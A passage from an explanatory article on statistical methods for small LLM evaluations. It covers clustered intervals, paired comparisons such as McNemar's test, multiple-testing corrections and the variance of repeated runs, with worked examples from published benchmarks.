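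Even a good interval method can fail if it treats related items as independent. Anglin simulated a model that classifies texts by 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts from each and a true accuracy of 90%. Differences between people accounted for only about a tenth of the variance, but Agresti–Coull intervals that ignored those differences contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

### Why six categories are too few

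Miller's formula works best with many clusters, and all three benchmarks in the table have at least 250. With A's six categories as clusters, it gives 8.4 points instead of 9.1, because it effectively divides by six rather than five. Multiplying the variance by 6/5 corrects most of the difference.

A bigger problem is that six scores are too few to estimate an SD precisely. If category scores were normally distributed, an estimate of 9.1 points from six scores would be compatible with a true standard error anywhere from about 6 to 22 points. A single category can also change the estimate a lot, and leaving out table reading would lower it to 6.4 points.

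Economists know this problem well because they often have data from only a few states or schools. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, when there are few clusters. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, says that most of the theory guarantees reliable results only for a very large number of clusters, and that researchers can't know when they have enough. Economists are still working on corrections, and *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) found that its corrected tests can give substantially different results from the standard ones when there are few clusters.

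Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian method that let accuracy vary between clusters gave the right coverage. The ordinary and clustered formulas did not. The simulated clusters varied in the way the Bayesian method assumes, but real categories may not.

Anglin solves this by putting a smaller number of questions into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. For A, adjusting for the correlation within categories reduces 48 questions to about 23. Because there are only six categories, Anglin also uses the t-distribution, which replaces 1.96 with 2.57 and has the same effect as reducing 23 to about 13. Wilson's interval for A then runs from about 48% to 91%, compared with 61% to 85% when the categories are ignored. Intervals with both adjustments had roughly the right coverage in Anglin's simulations, which included samples of as few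 as five people.

But those simulations drew people at random, and test writers don't choose categories that way. A writer who picks six topics that are easy to write questions about may leave out the kinds of work that models find hardest, and even the interval from 48% to 91% doesn't account for that.

More questions in the same six categories would reduce the standard error for new categories, but only to about 7 points, even with thousands of questions in each. This limit is 17/√6, where 17 points is the estimated SD of A's true accuracies across categories. Adding categories works better. In a similar case, Anglin calculates that 400 texts, with an accuracy of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, give a margin of error of 9.3 points if each person wrote 50 of them, but 4.3 points if each wrote ten.

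## How can two models be compared on the same questions?

The intervals for A (61% to 85%) and B (48% to 75%) each describe one model. Comparing the models requires a standard error for the difference between their scores. When both models answer the same questions, this standard error is usually smaller than their separate standard errors suggest, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores.

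### How much of the shared difficulty cancels

Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of this shared difficulty, and the variance of the difference shows how much. Let a and b be the distances of the two models' scores on a question from their own means. The difference between the scores is then a − b from its mean, and (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over the questions gives

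variance of A − B = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

The covariance, which is the average of ab, is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right. If A's and B's right answers were unrelated, both models would be right on about 22 or 23 of the 48 questions. They are both right on 27, so the covariance is 27/48 − 0.75 × 0.625 ≈ 0.094.

| | Variance per question | SE of the gap | 95% interval for A − B |
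|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.188 + 0.234 = 0.422 | 9.4 points | −6 to 31 points |
| Paired | 0.422 − 2 × 0.094 = 0.234 | 7.1 points | −1 to 26 points |

Without the usual n − 1 correction, the paired standard error would be 7.0. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, measuring the gap this precisely would have taken about 86 questions per model.

Pairing two models' scores by question reduces the variance of the gap between them more when the scores are more strongly correlated. The correlation here is 0.45. If both models' scores have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by one minus the correlation. Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third in one example, but Miller's formula gives a half.

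Miller recommends publishing the difference, its paired SE and the correlation for each pair of models. With the correlation, a reader can calculate the paired SE from two ordinary ones:

paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

Pairing doesn't remove run-to-run variation, because that variation is independent between the two models. It also doesn't make related questions independent, so if several questions share a passage, the evaluator should apply the clustered formula to the differences.

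### Counting only the disagreements

For right-or-wrong answers, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If A and B were equally good, each of their 12 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to three, in either direction, is

2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.15

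The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads in 12 tosses. A ten-to-two split would have given 0.04, below the usual 5% cutoff.

A more lopsided split can be stronger evidence even when the models disagree on fewer questions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an invented case in which a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one. The p-value is 0.04, and the other 11 items, on which the methods agree, don't affect it.

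The length of the test therefore affects the p-value only by changing the number of disagreements. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% on 268 research questions and Llama 4 Maverick scored 17.9%. That lead of about six questions had a p-value of 0.155, almost the same as for model A's six-question lead on 48 questions. In the physics test, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems and Opus 5.5 solved 46 of those 49, so all three disagreements favored Astra and the p-value was 0.25. The exact test can't give a p-value below 5% with fewer than six disagreements.

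There are several versions of McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation with a continuity correction:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts of disagreements. For nine and three, the formula gives 25/12 ≈ 2.1, and the p-value is again 0.15. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split on each side and gives 0.09.

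Arawjo prefers mid-p for small tests because the exact version is too cautious. In simulations where the models didn't truly differ, the exact test found a significant difference 1% of the time and mid-p 2%, both below the allowed 5%. When the models did differ, the exact test detected the difference 28% of the time and mid-p 33%. A's lead isn't significant under either version.

### The probability that A is better

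A buyer may find a p-value of 0.15 hard to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend calculating the probability that one model is better, which a Bayesian method can give directly. A program draws thousands of plausible accuracies for each model from its posterior, Beta(37, 13) for A and Beta(31, 19) for B, and counts how often A's is higher. This gives a probability of about 0.90 that A is better.

That calculation does not account for the pairing. A simple paired version applies the Dirichlet posterior, described earlier for F1, to the four possible outcomes: both models right (27 questions), only A right (9), only B right (3) and both wrong (9). The probability that A is better then rises to 0.95.

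"Not significant" and "95% likely to be better" are compatible descriptions of the same 12 disagreements. The paired method gives a 0.046 probability that B is better. The mid-p value is exactly twice that, 0.092, because it counts uneven splits in both directions. The exact test's 0.15 is higher because it counts the full probability of a nine-to-three split, while the mid-p value counts half.

The p-value and the Bayesian figure also measure different things. A p-value is how often two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven, not the probability that the models are equally good. The Bayesian figure is the probability that A is better, but it depends on a starting assumption that large gaps between models are quite plausible and an exact tie has zero probability. If B were a slightly modified copy of A, a sensible starting assumption would favour small gaps, and the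 evidence for A would look weaker.

Someone who has to choose today between the two models at the same price should choose A, but publishing the claim that A is better would take more data. The size of the gap is very uncertain. The paired posterior gives a probability of about 0.8 that A is more than 5 points better, and its interval for the gap runs from −1 to 26 points.

### An 8-point gap with SDs near 40

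*Performance of large language models ChatGPT and Gemini* (Neubauer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) shows how much pairing can matter. The researchers gave four models 150 multiple-choice questions on child psychiatry from a study guide for specialists. They asked each question ten times with the answers in random order, and scored it by the share of correct attempts.

| Model | Mean accuracy | SD across questions (points) |
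|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.3% | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.3% | 36.4 |
| ChatGPT o1-mini | 76.7% | 35.3 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 78.9% | 37.0 |

A paired t-test gave p = 0.003 for the 8-point difference between the two Gemini models' means, even though their mean ± SD ranges overlap almost completely. The ranges overlap because the SDs are nearly five times as large as the difference, but the test divides the difference by its paired SE, not by the SDs.

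The published correlation between the two models' scores, 0.641, makes it possible to reconstruct the result:

1. The variance of the differences is 39.7² + 36.4² − 2 × 0.641 × 39.7 × 36.4 ≈ 1,048, so their SD is about 32 points.
2. Dividing by √150 gives a paired SE of 2.6 points.
3. The 8-point gap is therefore about three standard errors.

Without pairing, the SE would be 4.4 points and the p-value about 0.07. The same data would then have missed the 5% cutoff.

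The standard deviations (SDs) are large mainly because most questions were very easy or very hard for the models. On 12 questions, the four models together averaged less than 10%. Those questions increase every model's SD but add little to the differences between models.

Neubauer and colleagues found no significant difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and either ChatGPT model. They had not planned to compare Gemini 1.5 Flash with the ChatGPT models, so they did not test the largest gap in the table, 10.6 points. Readers can't assume that untested pairs perform equally.

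### A tie at 94% and a third model at 79.5%

In *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, Cho and Sekaran (2026) tested three models once on each of 83 official sample questions for the UK's specialist neurology exam. ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini Pro each got 78 right (94.0%), and Claude Opus 4.6 got 66 (79.5%).

| Comparison | Questions only the first model got right | Questions only the second got right | Exact McNemar p | After Holm correction |
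|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 13 | 1 | 0.0018 | 0.0055 |
| Gemini and Claude | 14 | 2 | 0.0042 | 0.0084 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ChatGPT's lead over Claude is similar in size to A's lead over B (14.5 points compared with 12.5) and comes from a similar number of disagreements (14 compared with 12). But its p-value is about 80 times smaller, because 13 of the 14 disagreements favour ChatGPT. The disagreements between A and B are more evenly split, so a new set of questions could more easily reverse their order.

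ChatGPT and Gemini had equal scores, but one may still be better than the other. They disagreed on four questions, and the paired standard error is about 2.4 points, so the result is compatible with a true gap of 4 points in either direction.

Cho and Sekaran's main analysis used a mixed-effects logistic model, which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together:

log(odds of a correct answer) = effect of the language model + effect of the question

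The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The method assumes that the question effects follow a bell-shaped curve and estimates the curve's SD from the data, which here was 2.66. A question one SD harder than average therefore divides a model's odds by e^2.66, or about 14.

A mixed model estimated Claude's odds of a right answer at 0.09 times ChatGPT's, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.46. Claude answered 66 of the 83 questions correctly and ChatGPT answered 78, which gives a raw odds ratio of about 0.25. The mixed model's ratio is more extreme because it compares the two on a question of the same difficulty, whereas the raw scores mix questions that nearly every model gets right with questions that few do. The difference in raw scores, about 14 percentage points, is easier to interpret than either odds ratio.

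When two LLMs answer each question once, the mixed model adds little to McNemar's test, but it can also handle several LLMs, repeated runs and categories in one analysis. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more LLMs, also showed a difference among the three (p = 0.0002).

The statistics can't show what caused Claude's lower score. Cho and Sekaran list a "thinking mode" for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude, so a difference in settings may explain part of the gap. The sample questions were also public, and one model's training data may have included more of them than another's.

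### Estimating the paired error from a published table

Most results tables give only average scores, from which nobody can count disagreements. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired variance was usually close to the variance of a single model's scores:

variance of A − B ≈ p(1 − p)

Here p is the accuracy of either model, because the rule is for models with similar scores. The SE of the gap is then about the same as one model's ordinary SE, so a gap of two ordinary SEs is significant, compared with 2.8 when the models answer separate questions.

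Wang explains the rule with a simple theory. Suppose both models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, and u varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which makes many questions very easy or very hard. The difference between their scores on one question then has variance 2u(1 − u). This averages p(1 − p) across questions, half the unpaired variance of 2p(1 − p). The models' scores therefore have a correlation of 0.5.

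The rule works fairly well in the cases above. For ChatGPT and Gemini in neurology, it gives an SE of 2.6 points, compared with 2.4 calculated from their disagreements. For A and B, it gives 6.3 points using A's accuracy and 7.0 using B's, compared with 7.1 from the full data. But A's 12.5-point lead would be just significant with an SE of 6.3 and not with 7.0, so the rule is too rough for borderline cases.

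Wang also reports exceptions when two models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test. The questions one model gets right are then nearly unrelated to those the other gets right, and the paired variance is closer to the unpaired variance.

HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, shows what the choice of method is worth. For models with about 50% accuracy, Wang gives these approximate figures:

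| Method | SE of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing alone reduces the smallest detectable gap by a third, using answers the evaluator already has. Averaging over runs requires more answers but removes much of the variation that pairing can't.

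### Which paired interval works with few questions

The textbook interval for a paired difference, like the one for a single score, can wrongly shrink to zero width. If two models scored the same on each of the eight questions in a category, the interval would run from 0 to 0.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulations with pairs of models, usually making the two models' answers positively correlated. In small tests, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true gap between the models much too rarely. They recommend a paired Bayesian method that estimates the correlation along with the accuracies, and consider the unpaired Bayesian method a reasonable, easier alternative, although its intervals can be wider.

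Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which isn't Bayesian. It adds one disagreement in each direction and two questions to the total, then applies the textbook formula. For A and B, the counts become 10 and 4 out of 50, and the interval runs from −2 to 26 points. For two models that agree on all eight questions, it runs from −28 to 28.

The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true gap in Arawjo's simulations.

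| Method | 15 questions | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Unpaired Bayesian | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Paired Bayesian | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

The bootstrap looks especially bad here because Arawjo included many extreme cases, such as pairs in which nearly all the disagreements favour one model. On samples from real benchmarks, the bootstrap's coverage was 83% with 15 questions and 95.5% with 100.

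Arawjo chose Bonett–Price over the paired Bayesian method because its coverage was higher in the least favourable scenario, at 91.7% compared with 89.0%. Bonett–Price also produced fewer false findings (1.2% against 2.3%), but both rates are well below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian method detected more of the true differences (24% against 20%). Arawjo adds that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions.

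The two recommendations differ less than they appear to. Bowyer and colleagues again used a set-up that suited their own method, while Arawjo gave more weight to the worst case. For 48 questions, either recommended method is adequate, and Bonett–Price is easy to calculate by hand.

### Six categories instead of 48 questions

An evaluator can also compare the models category by category. A's lead over B, in percentage points, is:

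| Fact recall | Definitions | Comparison | Causes | Arithmetic | Table reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 | −12.5 | 25 |

The simplest method is the sign test, which counts the categories each model wins and leaves out ties. A wins three categories and B wins one. Four coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven 63% of the time, so p = 0.63. With six categories, the sign test can reach significance at the 5% level only if one model wins all six.

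The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the gaps. It ranks the four nonzero gaps from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks on each side. B's only win is the smallest gap, so B has a rank sum of 1 and A has 9. Two of the 16 possible combinations of signs would give B a sum of 1 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/16 = 0.25.

A t-test uses the gaps themselves, which have a mean of 12.5 points and an SD of 19.4, so the SE is 19.4/√6 ≈ 7.9 points. The p-value is about 0.17, and the 95% interval for the mean gap runs from −8 to 33 points.

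All these tests use the same answers, and the p-value falls as the test uses more of the information in them. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.15, which applies to new questions like these 48. The t-test's p-value is close to that, but it applies to new kinds of question because the test treats the six categories as a sample.

Pairing scores by category helps even more than pairing them by question. If the two models had been tested on different categories, the SE of the gap would be about 14 points rather than 7.9. Much of that uncertainty comes from table reading, which lowered both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels out when the scores are paired.

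Machine learning researchers often face the same problem on a larger scale when they compare two methods across many datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two methods and the Friedman test for three or more. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks, and follow-up tests then find which methods differ. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, cover comparisons between all pairs of methods in more depth.

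These tests count each dataset once, so they suit someone who wants to know which method will do better on a new dataset. They work poorly when each unit is a single right-or-wrong question, because most of the ranks are then tied. In Arawjo's simulations with such questions, the Friedman test and its usual follow-up singled out the best model only 8% of the time, compared with 23% for better methods.

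Wang suggests another way to combine benchmarks, which is to divide the gap on each one by its paired SE to get a z-score, then divide the sum of the z-scores by the square root of the number of benchmarks. This method can be applied to an invented example in Miller's paper, where the model Galleon beats Dreadnought by 2.5 points on one mathematics test (SE 0.7) but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval (SE 2.1) and by 2.7 on another mathematics test (SE 1.7).

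Dreadnought wins two tests out of three, but only Galleon's win is significant. The z-scores are 3.6, −1.5 and −1.6, and the combined score is 0.3, which favours neither model. Weighting each test by the square root of its number of questions would give 1.8 in Galleon's favour. The choice of weights can therefore change the result, as it can with average accuracy.

### The more tests, the more false findings

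Testing each category separately to find out where A is better raises the chance of a false positive. If A and B were equally good in every category, six independent tests at the 5% level would have a 26% chance of at least one error, the same as six separate 95% intervals.

With eight questions per category, the exact McNemar test can reach significance at the 5% level only if the models disagree on at least six questions and all the disagreements favour the same model. A's largest lead in any category is three questions, so none of the six tests could be significant. A non-significant result in such a small category is therefore almost no evidence that the models perform equally well.

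Larger benchmarks do need a correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 cutoff by the number of tests, so with six tests each p-value must be below 0.0083. Holm's method, which Cho and Sekaran used, always detects at least as many differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. With three tests, it raised a p-value of 0.0018 to 0.0055 and one of 0.0042 to 0.0084.

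*SyntaxBench* (2026) compared pairs of models in 18 combinations of task and number of worked examples. Without a correction, 18 independent tests would have a 60% chance of producing at least one false finding. After a Bonferroni correction within each pair, GPT-OSS-20B was significantly better than DeepSeek-R1-32B in nine combinations and worse in none, which is a convincing pattern. Between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, the difference was significant in only three combinations, and the older model did better in two of them.

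The number of significance tests grows even faster when comparing many models, since ten models make 45 pairs. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's, for question sets with fewer than 30 questions. For larger sets, the usual recommendation is the Romano–Wolf procedure, which uses resampling to account for all the models answering the same questions. But the choice makes little difference. In the simulations with right-or-wrong answers, both procedures singled out the best model 23% of the time, and plain Bonferroni did so 21% of the time.

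### Significant in one category but not in another

If A is significantly better than B on legal questions but not on medical ones, that doesn't show that A's advantage is specific to law. Concluding that it does is a common mistake, and a correction doesn't prevent it.

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, explain that one effect can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. If one effect is 25 and another is 10, each with an SE of 10, only the larger one is significant. But the difference between them is 15 with an SE of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

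The problem also affects p-values well above and below the cutoff. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares p = 0.2, which most people would ignore, with p = 0.005, which many would consider very strong evidence. The results behind them are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only 1.1 times its standard error.

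To find out whether A's advantage varies between categories, an evaluator should therefore test whether the gaps between A's and B's scores vary more than chance alone would produce. The variance of the difference on one question is about 0.24, so with eight questions per category, chance alone would give the gaps an SD of √(0.24/8) ≈ 0.17, or 17 points. The six observed gaps have an SD of 19 points, and a chi-square test of that excess gives a p-value of about 0.28.

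The data are compatible with A having the same lead over B in all six categories, even though A scores much higher on comparisons in the table and B scores slightly higher on arithmetic. A buyer who needs a model for arithmetic therefore has no good reason to prefer B.

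## How much would the scores change if the models answered again?

A's lead over B comes from 12 questions that only one of them got right, and each model answered them only once. If both models took the test again, some of their answers would probably change. This run-to-run variation is separate from the uncertainty due to the choice of questions, and error bars often cover only one of the two.

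### Why a model doesn't repeat itself

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being picked. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

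Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order depends on which requests the hardware processes together in a batch. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison's *11th September 2025* (2025), attributes most of the variation to changing server load, so a model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

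Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On one set-up, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a point, so the model picked it and the rest of the reply changed. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest, had an SD of 9 points across the 12 set-ups. The SD fell to zero with 32-bit numbers, but these double the memory and running time.

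Evaluators who run models themselves can also fix the order of additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this, though it then runs about 34% slower on average. The software can also repeat random choices if the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random draws.

Other differences between test set-ups shift scores consistently. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey in which one model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running the test. In Verma's own test, limiting replies to eight tokens instead of 1,024 cut another model's score from 93% to 0.08%, because the replies ended before the answer. Repeating a test with the same settings can't reveal this kind of problem, because it affects every run.

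### Two kinds of variation in one score

Let pᵢ be the probability that a model gets question i right. A single answer to that question has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this over all questions is the within-question variance. The between-question variance measures how much the probabilities themselves differ. For right-or-wrong answers, the two always add up to the total variance, because the pᵢ² terms cancel:

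average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)² = p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's average accuracy. If the model answers each of n questions K times, Miller's formula for the variance of the mean score becomes

(between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / n

Suppose A always gets 30 of the 48 questions right, always gets six wrong and has an even chance on the other 12. It would then average 36 right, which matches its actual score. Its within-question variance is 12/48 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so its between-question variance is 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125. A's score would have an SD across runs of √(0.0625/48), or 3.6 points, and the choice of questions would contribute a standard error of √(0.125/48), or 5.1 points. Together they give the same 6.25 points as before, since 3.6² + 5.1² ≈ 6.25².

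If B had the same within-question variance, the gap between the models' scores would have an SD across runs of √(0.125/48), or 5.1 points. A's lead in a given run would typically be two or three questions above or below its long-run average.

An evaluator can estimate the SD across runs by running the test twice and counting the questions whose result changes. The estimated SD, in questions, is the square root of half that number. For A, about six of the 12 uncertain results would change, which gives √3 ≈ 1.7 questions, or 3.6 points.

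The NIST study's two BIG-Bench Hard tasks both had average scores near 83%. At that accuracy, the variance between questions and the variance between repeated answers to the same question add up to about 0.14, so a model with more of one must have less of the other. The variance came more from repeated answers on the logical arguments, where the models were less consistent, and more from differences between questions on the table problems. Repeated answers would therefore improve the precision of the score more on the logical arguments.

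### Twenty runs of a 30-problem contest

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary between runs by testing nine small models with 20 seeds each. Two of the three tests were AIME 2024, where one answer is worth 3.3 points, and AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. They reported SDs of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

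The upper figure is too high for an SD. If a model's answers to 30 problems are independent, the SD across runs can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the researchers' own table of ten-seed results, the AIME SDs are mostly between 2 and 9. Fifteen points is more likely to be the difference between the best and worst runs, since an SD of 4 would typically produce that range in 20 runs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, also gives 15 points as a spread between seeds.

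Even an SD of 5 points is large compared with the improvements researchers often claim. Several teams trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. The table shows Hochlehnert and colleagues' results on AIME 2024, and the last column is calculated from their means and SDs.

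| Model | Mean of ten runs | SD across runs (points) | Lead over original, in SEs across reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7% | 4.8 | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 | 3.2 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues stress that the recent gains fell within the spread of the original model's runs, so a single run can't establish them, though they may still be real. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as one run. DeepScaleR's mean is above the original model's by less than two of the original model's SDs but by 3.2 standard errors, and the researchers accept the improvement as real.

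Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, ran models 50 times each on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Their chart shows scores from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 70% to 100% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The chart's smoothed curves probably exaggerate the extremes. The DeepSeek model's SD was 5.8 points, and 50 runs with that SD would usually span about 26 points, not the 40 shown.

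Abdin and colleagues found that even two averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points. This fits an SD of 5.8 points for single runs, since the difference between two such averages would then have an SD of 5.8 × √(2/5), or 3.7 points.

Scores varied much less on larger tests. The SD of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was 6.3 points on AIME 2025, 2.7 on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 0.5 on Omni-MATH, which has more than 4,000 problems. From the AIME figure, the square-root rule predicts 2.5 for GPQA-Diamond and 0.5 for Omni-MATH.

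### Measurements from 2026

AIME 2026 also has 30 problems. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) used it because the contest took place in February 2026, so models were less likely to have seen the problems in training. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested small models on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests and averaged eight answers to each problem. If a single run had an SD of 6 points, the average of eight runs would still have an SD of 6/√8, or about 2.1 points.

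Researchers have also repeated small tests of other skills. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested how well ten models operate particle physics software, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra do tasks on a computer. *GateTruth* (2026) tested Anthropic's models on chip design, and *Jais 3* (2026) tested a family of Arabic-centred models.

| Evaluation | Questions or tasks | Runs | SD across runs (points) |
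|---|---|---|---|
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | 28 | 5 | 1.3 (average of ten models) |
| *cua-speedrun* | 50 | 5 | 1.8 |
| *GateTruth* | 60 | 3 | 1.9 (Opus), 2.5 (Sonnet) |
| *Jais 3*, most variable benchmark | 100 | 3 | 3.1 (average of the models) |

These SDs are mostly smaller than those on AIME, partly because many results were the same in every run. In the particle physics test, 82.5% of model-task pairs either passed all five runs or failed all five. The tests are too different to show whether newer models are steadier in general.

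Some recent models' scores still vary a lot between runs. *When Elo Lies* (2026) calculated models' ratings from their solutions to problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site. In three runs on the same problems, MiniMax-M2's average ratings were 1832, 1503 and 1483, while Kimi K2's differed by at most 29 points.

An SD from three runs is also a rough estimate. If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, Opus's SD of 1.9 points is compatible with a true SD from about 1 to 12 points.

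### When a small SD hides a large uncertainty

An SD over runs doesn't capture variation from the choice of questions, so it can be tiny even when a comparison between two models is very uncertain. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs, including partial credit, with an SD of 1.8 points. The standard error of that average is 0.8 points if the tasks stay the same.

The results for individual tasks suggest a much larger uncertainty about new tasks. Astra earned full credit on 42 of the 50 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on the other six in none. It therefore fully solved 87.2% of the tasks on average, with a standard error of about 4.6 points from the choice of tasks. Another 50 tasks might easily include three or nine that Astra can't fully solve instead of six, and further runs on the original 50 wouldn't show how many.

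Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, averaged 64 answers to each question, which almost eliminated run-to-run variation. When they repeated the procedure, no score in the table below changed by more than 1.4 points. But the same models did much worse on the next year's contest.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
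| 1.5B | 31.2% | 23.7% | 7.5 |
| 7B | 54.4% | 40.0% | 14.4 |
| 14B | 69.2% | 52.0% | 17.2 |
| 32B | 71.8% | 56.6% | 15.2 |

The 2025 problems may have been harder, or the models may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training. Either way, someone who read "54.4 ± 1" as a measure of the 7B model's ability at contest mathematics would have been far too confident.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) averaged eight runs and called its results "statistically reliable" because the gains were much larger than the SDs across runs. That supports a claim about the same questions, but it is a mistake to extend the claim to new ones. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) collected 50 answers to each contest problem and avoided this mistake by treating the problems, not the answers, as the units in its significance tests.

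Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce but no more accurate. Zhu and colleagues also tested models with 16 fixed seeds, using each seed for up to 16 answers per question. In 37 of 48 cases, the smallest model's average never changed after the first answer, so the extra answers were mostly copies. The averages varied far more between seeds than the 64-answer averages had between repeats. With a lucky seed, a small model sometimes matched or beat a larger one.

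### What repeated answers buy

Repeated answers reduce only the within-question part of the variance, so they help more when that part is large. Miller calculates the effect for a test where the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. With K answers per question, the variance of the mean falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of what it is with one answer. Two answers reduce it by a third and four by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

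Extra answers may narrow the error bar less on real tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, which left little variation to average out. The table compares how much extra answers narrow the error bar in Miller's example, for model A with the split assumed earlier, and for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study.

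| Answers per question | Miller's example | Model A | Median model on programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% narrower | 9% | 7% |
| 4 | 29% | 13% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 42% | 18% | 14% |

Zhou and colleagues calculate a maximum of 23%, even for the most variable model. They used a low temperature of 0.3 and point out that repeated answers would help more at higher temperatures or with more questions of medium difficulty.

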